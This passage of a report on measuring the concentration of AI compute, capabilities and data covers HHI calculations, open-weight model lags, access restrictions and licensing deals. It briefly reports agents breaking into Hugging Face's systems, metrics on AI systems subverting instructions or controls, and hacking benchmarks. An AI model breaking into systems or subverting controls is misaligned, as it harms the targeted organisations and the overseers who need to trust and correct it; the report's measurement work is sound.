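| One owner | about 1,300 | about 1,440 |
| Ten equal companies | about 1,270 | about 1,290 |

Together, smuggling and grouping change the HHI by at most 170 points, so it stays below the American threshold of 1,800. Ownership is much more concentrated by country. The five largest owners are all American, and their combined 71 per cent share alone contributes more than 5,000 points to a country-level HHI.

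American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, so a company's nationality does not show where its chips are. A later dataset, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, estimates location from customs records. About 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. China's share by location is about twice its share by ownership, but the two figures come from different records and periods, so the gap does not measure smuggling. Both figures omit any capacity that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, a practice that Epoch AI says American rules generally allow.

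The ownership series ends in December 2025, and the market has changed quickly since. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, equal to two-fifths of all the computing power Google owned nine months earlier. The rule that credits every TPU to Google is also becoming less reliable, because Broadcom planned to sell some TPUs directly to customers such as Anthropic.

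### The users

OpenAI and Anthropic have been among the largest users of compute while owning very little of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models). The ranges are 90 per cent intervals. SpaceXAI is the new name for xAI.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | Range |
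|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The figure for OpenAI is the best supported because the company has disclosed its electrical capacity, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its computing power grew even more, about seventeenfold, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are wide because their parent companies do not disclose how they divide their chips between frontier models and other work.

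Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which describes its estimates as tentative, puts the total in operation at the time at around 16 million. On these figures, the five used about 38 per cent. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems that recommend posts or advertisements, among other uses.

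An HHI for users therefore depends on the total used to calculate their shares. Within the group of five, it is about 2,200, equivalent to between four and five equal users. As shares of all working compute, the same five amounts contribute only about 330 points, compared with an HHI of about 1,300 for owners. The true figure for users is higher than 330, because it should include the other 62 per cent and should probably count DeepMind as part of Google. Even so, there is no evidence in these estimates that any one developer used as large a share of the world's compute as Google owned.

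The largest developers may soon use a much larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together had between 15 and 20 per cent of working compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share would grow by a third annually, from 20 per cent to 40 in about two and a half years and to about 80 in five. Epoch AI presents this as an illustration rather than a forecast, since chip production may not keep up.

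Contracts signed in 2026 are consistent with growth on that scale. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend 50 billion dollars on compute during the year, triple its 2025 spending, and the company internally forecasts more than 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. In April, Anthropic reached agreements with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of additional capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and found that its spending was growing faster than OpenAI's. Some of the contracted capacity will take years to come online.

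Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its rival xAI. The HHI for owners doesn't change, because xAI still owns the chips and can decide what happens to them when the contract ends. If we apply the deal to the compute that the five developers used at the end of 2025, Anthropic's total rises to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, xAI's falls to about 315,000, and the HHI within the group rises from about 2,200 to 2,360.

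### Stakes and exclusive deals

Both counts treat companies as separate even when one has invested in another. Amazon, for example, both supplies Anthropic and invests in it. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a report that Amazon agreed to invest as much as 25 billion dollars. A 2025 staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission examined partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including, according to Akimitsu, their effect on access to inputs such as computing power.

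Suppose four developers use 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent of a region's compute, which gives an HHI of 2,600. If one of the 30 per cent developers controls one of the 20 per cent developers, it makes more sense to count them as a single group. The shares are then 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the HHI is 3,800. The published shares are the same in both cases, so choosing between the two figures requires knowing which developers control others.

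Many investments leave a company neither independent of its investor nor controlled by it. Economists measure concentration in these cases with a modified HHI, which adds a term to the ordinary index for each pair of linked companies. The term multiplies the two companies' market shares by a weight that reflects how much each one's managers take the other's profits into account.

Suppose company A, with 30 per cent of the market, buys a quarter of company B, which has 20 per cent, but gets no say in how B is run. A now receives a quarter of B's profits, so it has less reason to take customers away from B. B has no stake in A and competes as before. The extra term is 0.25 × 30 × 20 = 150, and the modified HHI is 2,750. In a full merger, each company would treat the other's profits as its own, so the weight would be 1 in both directions. The extra 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200 points would bring the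 index back to 3,800.

The modified HHI can be higher for a partial stake than for a merger. If A's quarter stake came with full control of B, A would keep every dollar it earned but only 25 cents of every dollar B earned. A would therefore have reason to run B as though a dollar of A's profit were worth four of B's. The weight from B's side would be 4, and the index would reach 5,150. The calculation therefore has to treat an investor's voting rights and its share of the profits separately.

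The modified HHI assumes that linked companies compete in the same market, so it only partly fits Amazon and Anthropic. Amazon develops some large models of its own, but it is mainly Anthropic's supplier. Its Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and housed much of Anthropic's compute. If Anthropic used all of it, the site provided about two-fifths of the company's total. The index has no term for the influence such a supplier could gain by threatening to withdraw the chips.

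Developers have since spread their contracts across more suppliers. OpenAI, which relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, signed a cloud deal with Google in 2025 and another with Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic, which already used Amazon and Google, added CoreWeave and Colossus 1. A separate HHI for each developer, based on each supplier's share of its compute, would capture this change, but calculating it would require contract details that the companies mostly keep private.

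Even if the full contracts were available, it would sometimes be unclear which company's total should include certain chips. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI does not operate, and OpenAI receives part of the revenue. Including those chips might raise OpenAI's total by about 25 per cent. Including them would be reasonable in a study of who profits from compute, but less so in a study of who could switch it off.

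### Idle chips, other uses and efficiency

Purchased chips may not be running yet. CoreWeave reported in 2025 that installation took about three months, although it later cut this to weeks. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year, about 16 million would have been in operation if the typical delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. OpenAI's 1.74 million was about 9 per cent of the compute sold, but would have been 11 per cent of the compute in operation with a one-quarter delay and more than 14 per cent with a two-quarter delay. Nvidia also had 21 billion dollars of inventory that the ownership figures leave out.

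Companies also use their chips for different things. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own Gemini models. Third-party estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its compute to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Those chips may give Meta considerable influence over what its users read, but they don't help it build a frontier model unless it moves them to that work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers. A developer with the same total compute that used nearly all of it for research might build a stronger next model.

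The H100-equivalent measures only how fast a chip can calculate, but running a model also depends on memory and on how quickly chips can exchange data. An Epoch AI index that accounts for both suggests that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year. Compute measured by 8-bit calculations grew 2.6 times. An owner whose new chips have unusually good memory may therefore have gained more capacity than its share of H100-equivalents indicates.

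Better software can have a similar effect without any new hardware. A developer that learns to train an equally capable model with half the calculations can do as much as a rival with twice its compute. Its competitors can do the same if it publishes the method, but if it keeps the method secret, it can close the gap with a larger rival while every index of compute stays the same.

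## Capabilities: how far the rest trail the leaders, and who has access

Skill, unlike compute, can't be summed across actors and divided into shares. If ten models can each solve only the easiest tenth of an exam, together they solve no more than one does alone.

Treating test scores as market shares gives odd results. The table below shows scores, in per cent, from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The other models are closed, meaning their developers keep the parameters private. GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's, and Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic's. The last column gives the HHI calculated with the scores as shares.

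| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 2,500 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 | 2,501 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 | 2,641 |
| Exploiting flaws in browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 | 2,760 |

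Four equal shares give an HHI of 2,500. On PortBench, the index is only 141 points higher, even though Mythos Preview scores almost twice as high as GLM-5.2. The index also depends on the arbitrary choice of whether to count right or wrong answers. If we use each model's share of the wrong answers on the mathematics test, the HHI for the same four models is about 4,600.

### Distance from the leader

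Researchers instead measure how far each model is from the best one. The simplest way is to subtract its score from the best model's. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on PortBench is 38 points, but a gap of that size could be much harder to close on one test than on another.

A lag expresses the distance in time. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines it as

lag = D − T,

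where D is the date on which a developer released the model and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By then, however, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had a score of 60. The lag of 3.4 months measures a gap that GLM-5.2 has already closed, and does not predict how long an open-weight model will need to reach 60.

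We can also count the developers within a set distance of the best model, which shows how many alternatives customers would have if the leader refused to serve them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159 points. At least four developers, all American, had a model within 5 points of it. At least seven had one within 10 points, and the other three were Chinese. Whether the frontier looks entirely American therefore depends on the cut-off.

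### How far behind open-weight models are

Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. For each day, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

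This rule is generous to the followers. If the open-weight model's central estimate has to be higher than the older leader's, the lag is six months instead of four. The score gap averaged 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter figure. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, put the lag at three months and the score gap at about 7 points. The increase from three months to four is smaller than the two months that the stricter rule adds.

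*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the first comparison of this kind from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short hacking tasks, from ones a data analyst could attempt to ones that require an expert, and each model gets five attempts at each task. The second is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which the model has to carry out without help. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

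On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In the network attack, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because the test used only a few simulated networks, and because a model that stalls may be bad at long-term planning rather than at hacking. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

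Estimates for this single model vary by a factor of two.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| General capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

Some of the variation may come from whether developers can see the tests in advance. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI created itself.

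The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured. AISI and yaroslavvb measure it on the day an open-weight model comes out, while Epoch AI's daily average includes the wait for the next one. If a new open-weight model appears every three months and is always four months behind at release, the lag grows from four months to seven between releases. Measuring at release then gives a lag of four months, while the daily average is five and a half.

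Trends in the lag also depend on the test. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the recent trend on the Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. The average lag over 18 separate benchmarks showed no such trend and stayed just under five months. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag was longer in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) made that estimate in October for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

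A lag also doesn't show whether the follower is good enough to be useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the open-weight model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025. But they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

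### A steady lag and a widening gap

One common measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Researchers measure the length by how long the task takes a skilled person. If time horizons double every *d* months and a follower is *L* months behind, the leader's horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(L/d).

If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months and the follower is four months behind, the leader can do tasks twice as long as the follower can. Suppose the leader can do 16-hour tasks and the follower 8-hour tasks. A year later, after three doublings, they can do 128-hour and 64-hour tasks. The lag is still four months and the ratio is still 2, but the difference has grown from 8 hours to 64.

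A lag of seven months would make the factor about 3.4. If progress sped up and horizons doubled every two months, an unchanged four-month lag would mean a factor of 4. The leaders' advantage could therefore grow even while open-weight models remained four months behind.

How much this matters depends on the length of the job. A customer with a 40-hour job could use neither model at the start but either one a year later. By then, a customer with a 100-hour job would depend on the leader.

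### When followers catch up

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, turn this difference between customers into a general argument. They compare a developer that spends the same amount on training every year with one whose spending grows exponentially. Better chips and algorithms help both. After *t* years, the first has effective compute of aᵗC₀ and the second has bᵗC₀, where b > a > 1 and C₀ is what both started with. If P(C) is performance at a given level of effective compute, the question is whether

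P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

shrinks to zero over time.

The gap between the leader and a follower always closes if performance has an upper limit, as it does with a percentage score. The leader gets near the limit first and then has little room to improve, so the follower catches up. Fogelson and colleagues call such measures "meek", because developers with modest budgets eventually do as well as anyone, and call measures on which the gap persists "mighty".

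If a performance measure has no upper limit and its growth is reasonably regular, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. Log log C grows extremely slowly, rising only from 4.01 to 4.17 when compute rises ten-thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ operations.

The same improvement in a model can look bounded or unbounded, depending on how it is measured. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and fails if any step fails. A model with an error rate of ε per step completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. The error rates below are invented.

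| Period and developer | Error per step | Success on a 100-step task | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, leader | 0.1% | 90.5% | 693 |
| Now, follower | 0.2% | 81.9% | 346 |
| Later, leader | 0.01% | 99.0% | 6,931 |
| Later, follower | 0.04% | 96.1% | 1,733 |

On the 100-step task, the gap falls from 8.6 percentage points to 2.9. In task length, the leader's advantage grows from twofold to fourfold.

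Someone who needs a fixed task done will see the follower catching up, even as it falls behind for users who want to hand over ever longer projects. In chess, for example, engines may keep improving with more compute, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so further improvement makes no difference to a person who only wants to beat human players.

Fogelson and colleagues argue that if better performance is always valuable, actors that can keep raising their spending may be able to dictate terms to everyone else. If a fixed level of skill is enough, they argue, that skill eventually spreads, and export controls on chips only delay a rival. This includes dangerous skills, such as reliably helping a user to reproduce a software vulnerability. Some rewards fit neither case because they go to whoever ranks first. If a government gives a contract to the best model, the leader wins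 it however small its advantage.

### How well the assumptions hold

The argument assumes that followers keep benefiting from better chips and algorithms, even if more slowly than the leaders. In late 2026 that was getting harder for Chinese developers, which make most of the leading open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes tighter American rules on renting chips to them in other Asian countries, and reports that Z.ai had allegedly postponed releases as a result. American developers have also strengthened their defences against distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The article gives an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. If better chips and algorithms reached followers more slowly, convergence on a bounded measure would take longer, but it would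 still happen unless they stopped reaching followers entirely.

Developers behind the leaders can also improve their models without training a new base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows the initial run on large amounts of text. Post-training still takes compute, so this is not evidence that a developer can keep up for free.

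The main followers don't have fixed budgets either. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3 in 2024 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ to train V4-Pro in 2026, almost three times as many. A developer with constant spending would therefore probably trail the leaders by more than the open-weight lag.

The leaders, however, have to keep increasing their investment exponentially. They have done so until now, but Fogelson and colleagues point out that this can continue only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it. If it does not, the gap in compute may shrink.

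The theorem's most serious limitation is that it describes the long run, and on bounded measures the gap usually widens before it narrows. PortBench and the mathematics competition both have a maximum of 100 per cent, yet GLM-5.2 was 38 points behind on PortBench and 1 point behind in the competition. A regulator who relied on the programming gap eventually closing might wait years.

The theory gives no reliable estimate of the number of years involved. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under one well-known scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. The leader's tenfold improvement in the table would then need about three million times as much compute. But if halving the error rate doubles the time horizon, three doublings a year would require compute to grow more than 700,000-fold annually, which is implausible. Either the scaling law or the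 model of independent steps must be missing much of what has driven recent progress.

### Who can use the best systems

These comparisons depend on which models researchers can test, and several of the most capable systems of 2026 were not available to everyone. Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos models. OpenAI reserved the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers, and in October it published hundreds of mathematical results from a model it had not released.

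Leaving out systems that are not publicly released makes the leaders' advantage look smaller. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind GPT-5.5, the better of the two publicly released closed models in the table, and 36 points behind Mythos Preview, which is not publicly released. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the lag may be too short because it can only give an ECI score to models with enough public test results. Its dataset lists an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind as unreleased and gives it no score.

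A released model may exist in several versions. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the three closed models without the developers' system-level safeguards, which block some requests from ordinary users. Its scores therefore measure what the models can do for someone the developer trusts, which is more than they do for the public. A useful count of actors with access would separate the developer's staff, government testers, selected customers and the public, and record which functions each group can use.

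Restrictions and prices can also change quickly. By late November 2026, an OpenAI researcher was advertising GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, for 20 dollars a month, in a post quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. At that price, millions of people could afford a frontier model, but they would all still depend on one company to keep supplying it. In Dahl's terms, the number of users measures how many people the company might have power over, not how many hold power.

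Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Developers who publish weights also lose the ability to monitor use and ban users, as AISI points out. Criminals can therefore keep a model they download, just as anyone else can, and they can remove its safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. It also reports that the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk cover certain closed models but apparently no open-weight ones.

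Running the weights still requires hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented Nvidia data-centre chips, so a user without such chips may depend on a cloud company instead of the developer. Smaller models reduce this problem after a delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

A developer can also stop publishing its newest weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but it offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only through its own service. People who had downloaded Llama kept their copies but gained no right to its successor's weights. The open-weight lag could therefore grow suddenly if a few companies changed their policies, even if their technical progress continued at the same rate.

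### AI research that outsiders cannot see

A developer may gain most from a model before anyone else can use it, by using it to develop the next one. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and its own definition of "leading", so the figure isn't comparable with what other companies report. Google, for instance, has reported that AI generates half of its new code, but a company could have AI write nearly all of its code while people still chose every research project.

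*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to make such claims easier to check. Some concern how far automation has gone, such as the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and how spending and compute are divided. Others concern control: how often AI systems take part in high-stakes decisions, what their permissions allow, and how often they subvert instructions or controls. The metrics are most useful in combination. If a company lets AI make more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in the AI's work, that is more worrying than either change alone.

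Several of these measures bear directly on the distribution of power. Chan and colleagues worry that automation could remove human checks on decisions to develop dangerous capabilities, a concern similar to Stead and Hobbs's. Automation could also weaken the assumption that followers share in technical progress, if a leading company's AI systems find better algorithms and the company keeps them secret.

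Companies have commercial reasons to keep such data confidential, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of it privately, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but hide how automation is distributed across companies. If AI did 80 per cent of the research at one company and 5 per cent at each of four others of equal size, the industry average would be 20 per cent, the same as if all five were at 20. A regulator concerned about concentration would need each company's figures, even if it published only the average.

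It would also need the date each developer's staff began using a new model, test results for that model before any public release, and a list of the outsiders who had access to it. A developer whose staff use each model for six months before release could be half a year further ahead than a comparison of released models suggests. Outsiders can already estimate some of the other information needed. Chan and colleagues think independent researchers could use public sources to track researcher numbers and the division of compute, but neither would reveal much about a model that has never left the company.

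## Data: why its distribution is hard to count

Researchers can count words, images and records, but a concentration index for data also depends on how they treat copies, because several developers can hold the same text. Suppose four developers each have the same 10 trillion words from the public web, and one of them also has 1 trillion words of private messages. By volume, their shares are almost equal and the HHI is about 2,504, close to the minimum for four holders. If we count only text that only one developer holds, the developer with the private messages has the entire share and the HHI is 10,000.

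Neither figure measures the value of the private messages, which depends on how they are used. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, observe that a manufacturer would gain most from adapting a model to its own records of machinery, quality and supplies. The same records might add almost nothing to a general chatbot. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who distinguishes training data from input data. In his account, training data mainly affects who can enter a market, while input data, which a model uses while doing a job, affects the cost and quality of existing products.

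Four kinds of data matter most, and different groups hold them. Anyone with a crawler, a program that visits websites and saves their pages, can collect public web text. Publishers and online platforms control the collections that they license to developers. Companies that run chatbots hold the records of what users ask and how they respond. Synthetic data, which models generate for use in training, is available to anyone with a good enough model and the compute to run it. Some companies have several kinds. Google and Meta train models on material from YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and xAI trains on posts from X.

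### Websites that turn crawlers away

Website owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of a site. The file has no legal force, but the major search engines respect it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) used old copies of these files to measure how much web text AI developers could still collect with the owners' agreement.

Their audit, for a research group called the Data Provenance Initiative, covered about 14,000 web domains behind three open training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 3,950 were the largest sources of text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The researchers used monthly snapshots from a web archive, from January 2016 to April 2024. They measured text in tokens, the words and fragments of words that models process. They counted a domain's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt completely barred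 at least one of a list of crawlers run by AI developers and web archives.

| Text | Restricted in 2023 | Restricted in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All three datasets | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Largest sources | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest sources | 3% | nearly 45% |

Counting a domain as restricted when it bars any one crawler makes access look more closed than it was for most developers. By that measure, about 28 per cent of tokens in the largest C4 sources were restricted. Sites barred OpenAI from 25.9 per cent of these sources' tokens, Anthropic from 13.3 per cent and Meta from 4.1 per cent. The restrictions therefore affected the best-known developer most, and Longpre and colleagues think this tends to help its lesser-known rivals.

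The estimate depends even more on whether restrictions are counted from terms of service or from robots.txt. Between 45 and 55 per cent of the tokens came from sites whose terms of service restricted the use of their data in some way, compared with 5 to 7 per cent under robots.txt. Most crawlers ignore terms of service, but a court might take them into account.

When a site bars a crawler today, its text stays in existing datasets. The C4 dataset dates from April 2019, and the many people who downloaded it still have their copies. A newcomer can train on the old text but has trouble getting newer text, so it is at a disadvantage against a developer that crawled the same sites before they barred crawlers.

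*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) adds evidence from CommonPool, a dataset of images and captions drawn from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, yet its crawler was named in about 353,000 robots.txt files from the dataset's source websites. The paper attributes this to owners adding their objections after Common Crawl had saved the pages. This figure cannot extend the 2016–2024 series because it comes from a different dataset.

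Any future audit will also have to record site owners' choices in more detail. Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026) reported in November that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were adopting a new control for AI training, which the IETF, an internet standards body, was still considering. Microsoft was also letting sites decide separately about training and "grounding", which means using a page to support an answer to a user's question, without losing their place in Bing's search results. An audit that counted only sites that block a crawler outright would miss owners who allow the crawler but refuse training.

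### Reddit and the market for licences

A licence can give a few buyers lawful access to text that others may not use, and an exclusive licence gives that access to only one developer. Reddit's users have written one of the largest collections of online discussion. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping*, Reddit licenses these discussions to both Google and OpenAI, and a 2024 agreement lets Google train on them for a reported 60 million dollars a year.

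Even a licence open to every developer can concentrate data if few can afford it. At Google's rate, a licence would cost 15 million dollars a quarter. That is about 0.15 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, but 60 per cent of the budget of a start-up that spends 100 million dollars a year.

In July 2026, as the Google agreement neared its end, the Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit's executives had discussed whether to renew it. They were concerned that Google's AI-written answers gave searchers less reason to visit Reddit. The licensing income at stake was modest. Barchart's *Reddit Could Limit Google's Access to Its Content* (2026) puts Reddit's first-quarter revenue at 663 million dollars, with 625 million from advertising and 39 million from everything else, including AI licences. Yet the company lost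 about 3.2 billion dollars in market value when the news broke, more than fifty times Google's annual fee. Investors feared that Reddit would lose search traffic from Google as well as the fee.

Reddit began losing those visitors anyway. AdExchanger's *Google Plays Hardball With Schoolchildren; Reddit Upvotes Search Ads* reports that Reddit's search traffic fell steeply in October, and that the company announced a shift to login-only viewing around the end of that month. Its share price dropped by about a third.

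The fee alone would be a poor measure of who has power over whom. Reddit can withhold new discussions from Google, but Google can send Reddit fewer visitors, which threatens the advertising that provides most of Reddit's revenue. The login requirement also affects developers that are not party to the negotiations. Once Reddit enforces it, ordinary crawlers won't be able to collect new posts, and text that was public will be available mainly to companies with a contract. An audit of robots.txt files could miss this change, because Reddit can require a login without changing its robots.txt.

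Less is known about other deals. CNN signed a multiyear agreement with Google in October 2026 without disclosing the price, the products involved or whether Google may train on CNN's journalism, according to TheWrap's *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google*. Google has said it has more than 3,000 partners among publications, platforms and other content providers. If most of those agreements only let Google display or deliver content, that number would greatly overstate how many training licences it holds.

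Researchers can at least collect the deals that companies announce. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) ran monthly web searches about 36 model developers and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations, and the ties that involve data are the least unequally distributed. But public documents leave out private deals, so a developer with many secret licences would look less central than it is.

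### Whether more users lead to better models

Records of users' conversations with AI include requests, corrections and signs that an answer was useful. Outsiders cannot see how many such records a developer has, so they often use its number of weekly users as a proxy. That number counts a person who asks one question a week the same as a programmer who works with the model all day. It also doesn't show how much of the conversation the developer keeps for training. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer may get no records at all.

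Even the trend in usage can depend on the measure. Realtid's *Reddit har varit kung på internet i årtionden* reports that visits to Reddit fell by 13 per cent in the year to October 2026, according to the analytics company Similarweb, while Reddit's own count of weekly users rose by 16 per cent. The two trends may differ because each user is visiting less often.

User records could give a leading developer a lasting advantage if they improve its model, the better model attracts more users, and those users supply more records. The IMF's magazine published a strong version of this argument, in which competitors with less data cannot join the cycle (IMF, 2025).

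Korinek and Vipra agree that this feedback exists, but they don't think user data is the main source of improvement in AI models. They also cite Gans's finding that a trailing firm can benefit more from new data if returns to data fall quickly enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's error rate is 100/√n per cent, where n is the number of conversations in millions. The leader has 100 million conversations and the follower has 10 million. If both double their totals, the leader collects ten times as many new conversations, but its error rate falls only from 10 to about 7.1 per cent, while the follower's falls from about 31.6 to 22.4 per cent.

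| | Leader's error rate | Follower's error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10.0% | 31.6% | 21.6 points |
| After | 7.1% | 22.4% | 15.3 points |

The follower still makes about three times as many errors, but the gap in percentage points has narrowed. If users choose according to that gap, the leader's advantage in attracting them shrinks even as its lead in data grows. If quality rose in direct proportion to data, the same doubling would widen the gap.

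The history of GPT-4 is evidence against the strong version. In an early draft of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Korinek and Vipra expected a highly concentrated market with few players. OpenAI then had a clear technical lead, and at the end of 2023 its products and Microsoft's, which used OpenAI's models, accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI. By November 2024, models from 16 developers had outscored the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' votes. OpenAI's best model still led, but the ranking gave it only a 57.7 per cent chance of beating the fourth-placed developer's in a given comparison.

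OpenAI's large lead in users did not keep rivals from catching up in quality. This does not show that user data is worthless, because the rivals also spent heavily on compute and some had other private data. OpenAI kept that lead even after its technical lead shrank. Korinek and Vipra attribute some of leading firms' stability to users' tendency to stay with a product they know.

Forces other than user data could also concentrate the market. Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a larger developer can spread the cost over more customers, which is an economy of scale. A company can also sell the same model for checking code, planning holidays and editing text, which is an economy of scope. A developer that gains users while improving its model may be benefiting from either of these, so the effect of user data is hard to isolate from outside.

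Korinek and Vipra do not estimate that effect. A developer could measure it by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether they learn from user records, and comparing them on the same tasks. Counting the users who refuse to let a company train on their conversations would be a much weaker test, because a model can learn many of the same patterns from people with similar habits.

### Synthetic data and distillation

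Synthetic data lets a developer replace some human-made data with compute. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 forecast, made by someone outside OpenAI, that about 70 per cent of GPT-5's training data would be synthetic. If synthetic data works well, some power shifts from owners of large archives to owners of chips.

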